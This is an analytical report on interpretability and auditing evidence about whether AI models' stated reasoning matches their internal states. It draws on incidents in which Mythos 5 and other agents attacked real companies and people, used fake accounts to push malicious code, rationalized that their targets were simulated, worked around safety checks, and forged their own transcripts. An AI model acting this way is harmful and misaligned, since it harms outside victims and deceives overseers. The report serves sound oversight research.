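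The results of all these edits also fit a model that believed what it wrote and was reckless about the remaining risk. Suppose the model proceeds whenever it thinks there is less than a 50% chance that a target is real. Cues that raise its estimate from 5% to 30% would make it mention the possibility far more often without changing its actions, while a notice that raises the estimate to 99% would stop it. Resampling alone can't distinguish this model from one that avoided the question until it no longer could, though either would be unsafe to leave with an internet connection.

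### Doubt in the activations

The text alone could not show whether Mythos 5 had represented a doubt that it left out, so Anthropic looked inside the model with two tools. One, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation found just before a given word. When Mythos 5 wrote, without hedging, that its environment was simulated, the lens detected words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

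The difference is in the direction we would expect if the model were concealing doubt, but it is small, and the words may not have expressed doubt about the simulation. "Probably" fits naturally in a sentence that classifies something, and a model choosing between "this is simulated" and "this is probably simulated" might represent the extra word even if it is fairly sure. Nothing else in the investigation rules this out.

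The other tool was an NLA. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the NLA's descriptions included a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic counted only cases where the surrounding text didn't use the word "real" or question whether the environment was simulated, so the NLA wasn't just repeating the text. In one case, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the NLA's description included "a real Stripe Checkout page".

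The isolation experiment suggests a rival explanation. The NLA's verbalizer began as a copy of Mythos 5, and other copies judged most of these tool outputs to be real when shown them without the transcript. If an activation contained details of a payment page, the verbalizer might have judged the page to be real on its own, even if the model it was describing had concluded the opposite. The word "real" is also ambiguous, because a "real" checkout page could be one that works rather than one that belongs to an actual company.

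The template lens has no verbalizer, so it doesn't share that fault. But it detected uncertainty, not a conclusion that the targets were real, so it supports the NLA's reading only loosely. Two further experiments would help more. One is to count how often the NLA reports "real" in runs where every target is simulated, as a baseline for the 19%. The other is to edit "real" out of a description and steer with the difference, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the formula that rewarded even numbers. If the model's behaviour didn't change, the signal might not have influenced what it did.

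The researchers also applied the NLA while the model answered follow-up questions. In 2,430 answers, the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Of these, 103 (4%) produced what Anthropic calls a stable rationalization signal, meaning that the NLA described rationalizing at ten or more tokens in at least three of five attempts. Some descriptions referred to "building a justification for continuing".

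Repeating the translation doesn't remove a mistake that the verbalizer makes every time. Anthropic also points out a benign reading. In these answers, the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and it probably would have continued with the task, so an NLA that reported a justification for continuing might just have described the text. The phrase doesn't establish whether the model knew that the justification was a bad one.

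### A second model and a control group

Anthropic ran a more informative comparison on an internal research model, which it expects to be about as capable as Mythos 5. This model had also reached the real internet during an exercise and broken into outside systems. The researchers asked it 300 times whether it would continue if it were certain that its target was real, and in 225 answers it indicated that it would not. In 210 of those 225 cases it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. Ten of the 210 produced a stable rationalization signal.

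The researchers found no reliable signal in a control group of answers in which the model acknowledged that its targets were real and chose to stop. This suggests that the NLA doesn't report rationalizing just because someone questions a model about its conduct. It doesn't exclude the benign reading, though, because a model that stops doesn't need to justify continuing. A closer control would be a model giving a sound argument for continuing an exercise that really was simulated.

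The size of the control group also matters. If it contained only the 15 answers left over from the 225, a signal that appeared at the same rate of 10 in 210 would have been absent from all 15 about 48% of the time.

The research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, whereas Mythos 5 never tested this systematically. The research model was still biased against concluding that it was real. During that period it labelled 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw them one at a time labelled 66% that way. But the research model at least partly admitted the bias every time the researchers asked, and in 28% of answers it changed its mind and concluded that the environment was real.

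What the model wrote also seems to have guided its actions. In the original run, it recognised a real company's name and stopped attacking. When the researchers re-ran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original outcome may have been luck. It stopped every time when they started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when the statement was that the environment was simulated. Apart from one point where the NLA suggested rationalizing, Anthropic found no sign of an unspoken belief in the model's original reasoning that its environment was real. A biased belief explains most of this without any need to assume concealment.

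Text and behaviour agree even more clearly in the case of Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It wrote that the company was real but part of the exercise. Adding a record of the company's registration hardly changed how often it acted against the site (from 69% of re-runs to 67%). A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, most of which was harmless reading, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 said it continued because it had permission, and evidence about permission stopped it, whereas Mythos 5 said it continued because it was in a simulation, and most evidence against the simulation made no difference.

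### Why Anthropic trusts the text most

Anthropic calls the white-box results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that Mythos 5's statements failed to reflect its internal state. This is fair because the NLA can produce made-up claims, the lens scores single words, and both use activations from the same model. Their results agree with the follow-up answers, but a bias in the model's reasoning would explain those answers without any hidden belief.

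More surprisingly, the company trusts stated reasoning and follow-up answers the most, even though the stated reasoning had misled it in July. It says this is because researchers have the most experience interpreting text, whereas resampling and interpretability results depend on how researchers set up the method. That experience is a good reason to think investigators will understand a transcript, but a much weaker reason to think the transcript is true. When judging whether the model was candid, results that don't depend on its own account therefore deserve more weight than a general ranking of methods would give them.

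Anthropic's tests of an AI monitor illustrate the danger. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's stated reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning convinced it that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and tool outputs, it flagged about 50%.

The other methods also involve text. Language models graded most of the reasoning and answers, and Anthropic could not check all the judgements by hand. It has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will often make a similar error in both. By that standard, the rise from 11% to 88% is firmer evidence than the 4% of answers with a rationalization signal.

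Outsiders can check some of this because Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with METR. That access could help METR find out things it couldn't learn from a single transcript, such as whether training had rewarded this kind of reasoning.

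### A second incident and a second team

Mythos 5 also attacked real people during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise, ten of which included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the misconfiguration behind Anthropic's incident can't explain this one.

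Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas". AISI wrote in its first report that it could not be certain how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary that the model would have worked from just before it submitted the code, and replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They gave the model each version and either let it continue with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer.

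With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, where "continuing" includes preparing or attempting a harmful action. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

This is a wider gap between words and actions than Anthropic found, and it seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the notice always stopped the original upload. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its notice in the latest tool output, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary followed by up to 50 turns of further work. Anthropic's reminder about scope lost more than half its effect after three turns.

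The gap doesn't show that Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was real while it attacked. A direct question makes the model consider something it may never consider during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about real harm in only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model. The belief that produced the answer may therefore have played no part in the action. The results also depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked despite having answered that it would harm a real person, but only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap when the question was whether the maintainer was real.

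The second team also found biased reasoning. It listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human developers have such files. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although it was released that year. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

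Järviniemi and colleagues add that every invalid argument they saw favoured a simulation, and take this as a sign of motivated reasoning. This point is weaker, because they knew that the maintainer was real, and bad arguments are easier to notice when their conclusion is false. A fairer test would include some maintainers who were part of the exercise, and check whether the model argued just as badly that they were real.

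Another of their results is harder to dismiss. When they questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, it became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support this. Anthropic had found the same drift in a different exercise with different targets. The two teams discussed their findings and both used language models to simulate tools and grade text, so their results aren't fully independent. But neither the shared discussions nor a grader's general leniency would easily explain why the answers changed during a run.

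AISI's investigation can't confirm the hints that the model concealed doubts, because it relied heavily on the model's stated reasoning and its answers to questions. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence comes from the model itself and that it is unclear how to verify it. They are sharing their transcripts with METR for a separate review.

### Why newer models attacked less

Both organisations found that Anthropic's newer models behaved better. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's imitation of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The absolute rates depend heavily on the scenarios.

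XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. In September Anthropic had favoured training. It found less biased reasoning in the newer models on a test it had not used in training, and adding more alignment exercises to training reduced such reasoning further. AISI is more cautious. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

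Both explanations could be right, because training on alignment exercises might teach a model both to respect limits and to recognise such exercises. Anthropic's test doesn't separate the two effects, because recognising the test could by itself lead a model to reason more carefully.

Recognising an artificial environment can also have the opposite effect. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in Anthropic's imitation, they always first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A model may be more willing to attack if it believes that nothing is real, and less willing if it believes that someone is judging its conduct. A single measure of whether a model suspects a test would not distinguish between these beliefs.

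Investigators could try to distinguish AISI's concern from Anthropic's explanation by steering, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. They would suppress Mythos 5.1's internal representation of an alignment test, leave its representation of a simulation alone, and see whether its attack rate rose well above 0.3%. A large rise would support AISI's concern if steering with random directions didn't produce one too. If the rate stayed low, and investigators confirmed with other tools that the steering had removed the model's suspicion of an alignment test, Anthropic's explanation would become more likely.

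## What auditors and developers may claim from such evidence

Developers release models before anyone has settled questions such as why Mythos 5.1 attacked less often than Mythos 5. They still have to describe each model to customers and regulators, and auditors have to write reports. The claims they might make about a mismatch run from weak to strong, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | What it requires |
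|---|---|
| The model represented a concept at this point | A reading that beats a control and still works when the concept appears without the things that usually accompany it |
| The concept contributed to this output | A change to the representation that alters the output as predicted, when random changes of the same strength don't |
| The stated reasons omit a cause | Evidence that something caused the output, and a check that the text doesn't mention it |
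| These methods found no mismatch on these inputs | A list of the methods and inputs, and the rate at which the methods catch known mismatches of the same kind |
| No mismatch exists | A proof that covers every input and every way the text and the processing could differ |

The NLA's descriptions from the earlier experiment, in which a formula rewarded even numbers, are evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 represented the reward. The steering results are evidence that this representation contributed to the model's even answers. The model never mentioned the reward, so its text omitted a cause of those answers.

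The claim about the omission doesn't depend on white-box evidence, because removing the formula was enough to change the answers. The claim that the representation contributed is less certain, since steering may have made the model ignore the formula. An auditor shouldn't write that the model "concealed" the reward, since an omission doesn't show intent to hide it.

An auditor who ran only one weak probe could truthfully report finding no mismatch between a model's internal processing and what it says. That claim becomes informative when the auditor also reports how often the same methods caught mismatches planted to test them. Nobody can yet claim that a large language model has no mismatches at all, because formal proofs cover only very small networks or narrow properties.

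*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) proposes grading interpretation methods. At the lowest tier, the AI system must capture real relationships in its data, the method must accurately reflect how the system decides, and the result must be relevant to the people who will use it. Such grades could help an auditor choose tools, but an auditor can still claim too much from a good tool's results. For example, a probe that passes every test shows what information a model represents but doesn't show how the model uses it.

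### Rewriting a claim

In the summary of their work on NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues refer to cases where Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". Anyone can check what Claude did not say by reading the transcripts. What it believed is much harder to establish, and the evidence supports something closer to this:

Translations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts on seven of 16 evaluations, although the model's text never did. The rate of such mentions was 4% in 50 transcripts of ordinary use. Steering the model towards or away from its internal direction for a test changed the rate as predicted on the six evaluations where we tried it. We don't know how often such translations are wrong about what a model is thinking.

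The researchers give these details in the paper, but even a short summary can be accurate: "Translations of Claude's activations sometimes mentioned a test when its text did not." This describes what the researchers observed and lets readers judge whether the observation amounts to a belief. Similarly, if Anthropic had written in July 2026 that its models described their targets as part of the exercise, rather than that the models believed this, it would have had no inference to withdraw.

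### How reliable the methods could become

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He argues that behaviour is unreliable evidence of deceit, and compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He was encouraged by attribution graphs and by auditing games in which some teams used interpretability tools productively, but he also acknowledges how much was missing. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

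Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once thought interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but argued against this view in 2025. He objects that people who distrust behavioural tests often don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Its tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth for measuring progress. A model may also contain a long tail of messy rules of thumb that no simple explanation covers. Above all, an investigator who finds no deceptive mechanism can't tell whether she has overlooked one.

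Nanda still values interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Probes that need little compute could check everything a model does and trigger more compute-intensive checks when they flag a problem. Even a mediocre method helps if its errors differ from those of the other layers. Interpretability can also suggest explanations that investigators then confirm by other means. For example, NLA descriptions led researchers to the mistranslated training data behind Opus 4.6's Russian replies.

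Amodei and Nanda disagree less than it seems, because they use different standards. Nanda tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A scan that found 90% of problems would meet Amodei's goal of detecting most of them but fall far short of Nanda's standard. Meeting either standard would not justify claiming that a model has no mismatches.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could count as an evaluation in its own right. Two models can get the same benchmark score even if one reasons soundly and the other relies on brittle shortcuts, and only an examination of how they work would distinguish them. To serve as an evaluation, interpretability must make claims that are falsifiable (a test could prove them wrong), reproducible, and able to predict what the model will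 do in new cases.

Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose one neuron makes it choose the masculine "el", and that in the training text every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Both explanations fit the training text, so repeating the analysis on that text would not distinguish them. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors and male nurses would.

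Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three standards, and no family meets all three. Probes do best, passing on reproducibility and getting a "maybe" on the other two. That pass looks generous, because the wording of two instructions explained most of the variation in how well Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes worked. The standards are more useful for judging a particular finding than a whole family of methods. For example, when researchers swapped Haiku's Texas features for California ones, they predicted that it would answer "Sacramento", which the experiment could have disproved.

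*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests testing whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour. Researchers show people the explanation, ask them to predict what the model will do on new inputs, and compare their accuracy with that of people who haven't seen it. They can also ask people to propose fixes for the model's errors and count how many work. An auditor could include such a comparison in a report, though an explanation that helps people predict the model's behaviour may still be wrong about what causes it.

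The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since turned to more immediate uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs activation-based monitors in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

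The shift is happening partly because a model's text is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This increases the need for white-box monitors without making them more accurate. AISI warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring that many techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

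### What system cards report

Developers usually publish their evidence in a model's system card. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that its monitoring "did not find any instances" of the model hiding its abilities, acting with open malice, or carrying out long-running schemes to deceive people or escape oversight. This wording is careful because it claims only what the monitoring found. But Anthropic also writes that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and calls this "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". The two statements belong together because finding no instances means less when a model is good at avoiding detection.

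Anthropic's monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure includes only detected cases, so if the monitor missed half of them, the true rate would be twice as high. The company also says these actions were "aimed at completing the user's task rather than pursuing any independent goal", but a count of incidents cannot establish why the model acted. Evidence for that explanation would have to come from changing the task and seeing whether the behaviour changed with it.

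The card places its analyses of the model's internals in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. Anthropic therefore uses them mainly to judge how far to trust the behavioural results. This is sensible, because these methods can reveal a problem but can't rule one out.

Anthropic scored Mythos 5.2 transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs of states such as evaluation awareness, using a scale that cheema quotes. A score of 1 means the readings contain no sign of the state. Scores of 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the state isn't connected to anything the model does, and scores of 6 or more mean the readings connect the state to a concrete choice. The scale usefully separates representing a concept from acting on it, but a judge who sees a connection in the readings has not shown that the state caused the choice. Showing that would require suppressing the state and checking whether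 the choice changed. Without such a test, the 43% of transcripts that scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness don't show how often it altered the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's published findings on GPT-6 Astra mainly concern what an observer can learn from the model's text. They compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a comparison is easier to defend than an absolute claim, but it doesn't establish how much either model's reasoning leaves out. The card's count of runs in which Astra falsified data labels is more precise, because the card also gives the total number of runs and Apollo could check whether the labels were falsified.

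### Safety cases and the law

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The format doesn't require any particular kind of evidence, so a developer needs white-box evidence only if the argument depends on what happens inside the model.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, list claims that could form part of such an argument. They concern the AI monitors that watch agents working inside a developer. One claim is that the monitors cover every internal use of the agents. Another is that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and a third is that the monitors themselves can be trusted. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor might share the faults of the agent it watches.

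Staged attempts can provide evidence that monitors would detect a rogue agent. If the monitors caught all 60 attempts in a test, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about 5% of similar ones. The monitors would have to catch about 3,000 in a row to lower that limit to 0.1%. Even then, a real agent might try something the testers hadn't thought of.

In a 2025 essay, Amodei opposed legally requiring interpretability tests because the methods were so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should require. He instead recommended that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't prescribe tests of a model's internals.

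Anthropic has one compliance framework for that act and for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company describes it as a record of its protocols for assessing and reducing systemic risks, and doesn't tie it to any one kind of evidence. A developer could therefore probably meet its obligations with behavioural tests alone. Amodei's reason for not mandating interpretability tests still seems sound, but a disclosure rule could, without mandating any method, require developers who cite white-box evidence to publish the method's hit rate and false-alarm rate.

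### How long a claim lasts

A claim about a model's internals applies to the version the researchers examined. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 used the final snapshot from training, except where noted in the card. Further training changes the weights, and a probe built for the old version may no longer detect the same thing. An auditor would have to repeat at least some of the tests with known answers before relying on the probe again.

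Products with different names can share a model, though. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in the safeguards around them. A reading from one would also hold for the other on the same text, but a claim about which harmful answers reach users would not carry over, because Fable's safeguards block some of them.

A result from one setting may not hold in another, even when the model's weights stay the same. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a model's activations. A feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on its public website, where the model receives extra safety instructions. An auditor who tested only one setting should name it in the claim.

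Examining only a sample of tokens can further limit what a researcher may claim. Suppose a model represents a suspicion at 20 tokens of a 5,000-token response, and a researcher examines 50 tokens at random. She will miss all 20 about 82% of the time. If she examines 500, she will still miss all 20 about 12% of the time. A researcher who reports that the readings contained no suspicion should therefore state how many tokens she examined and how she chose them.

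Findings may also fail to transfer from one model to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two models to have the same mechanism. The parts might do the same job, sit in similar places, emerge at the same stage of training, connect to other parts in the same way, or correspond to similar regions in the space of the models' weights. A finding could transfer in some of these respects but not others.

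Trott tested this on a very simple mechanism, attention heads that look back at the previous token. For each head h, Trott measured

R = average of A(i, i − 1)

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head gives from token i to the token before it. In a four-token sentence, a head that gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention to the previous token scores 0.8. Trott applied this to Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starting points on the same data, and followed them through 16 stages of training.

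Heads that attend strongly to the previous token emerged after about 1,000 training steps in models of every size, and training progress alone explained 95% of the variation in the highest previous-token score. Larger models developed this attention somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions varied much more than their timing, especially between models of different sizes. A researcher who found such a head in one model could therefore expect to find one in another, but would have to search for its position again.

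These conditions were favourable because the models had similar designs and the same training data, and because looking at the previous token is useful for almost any text. A representation of being tested is more complicated, and different developers train their models in different ways, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a deception probe's error rate on Llama applies to Claude, or that the best layer for an NLA in one Claude model is also the best in the next.

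### Who can check

Outsiders can't easily check a developer's claims about a closed model's activations without access to the activations or to someone who will run the tests for them. They can test a method on open models, as Lek and colleagues did with the NLAs that Anthropic released, but the results may not hold for a closed model.

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an investigation without that access. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, but they couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

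The agents had researched how to forge or delete their own transcripts, and METR found small successful forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry notes that the words "activation" and "interpretability" don't appear in METR's 91-page report. Someone may still have examined the model's internals, but nothing in the report could support a claim about what the model represented. The reviewers could only describe what the transcripts contained, allowing for forgeries they might have missed.

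A developer that wants outsiders to check its conclusions should therefore keep the model and the exact inputs available after an incident. Without the model, nobody can resample its decisions or read its activations. Anthropic was better placed because its researchers could still run Mythos 5. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), the company announced plans for an independent review by METR alongside its own analysis. It also wrote that it believed the incidents partly reflected motivated reasoning, although that analysis was still under way. An outside reviewer could test this explanation properly only by rerunning the model, because "motivated reasoning" describes why the model reached its conclusions as well as what it wrote.

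Monika_j and Hobbhahn propose placing independent evaluators inside the developer to test its safety claims directly. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. With enough access, such evaluators could run white-box tests without the weights leaving the company. The developer would still control that access, so the evaluators' reports should state which models, tools and records they could use and which requests the developer refused.
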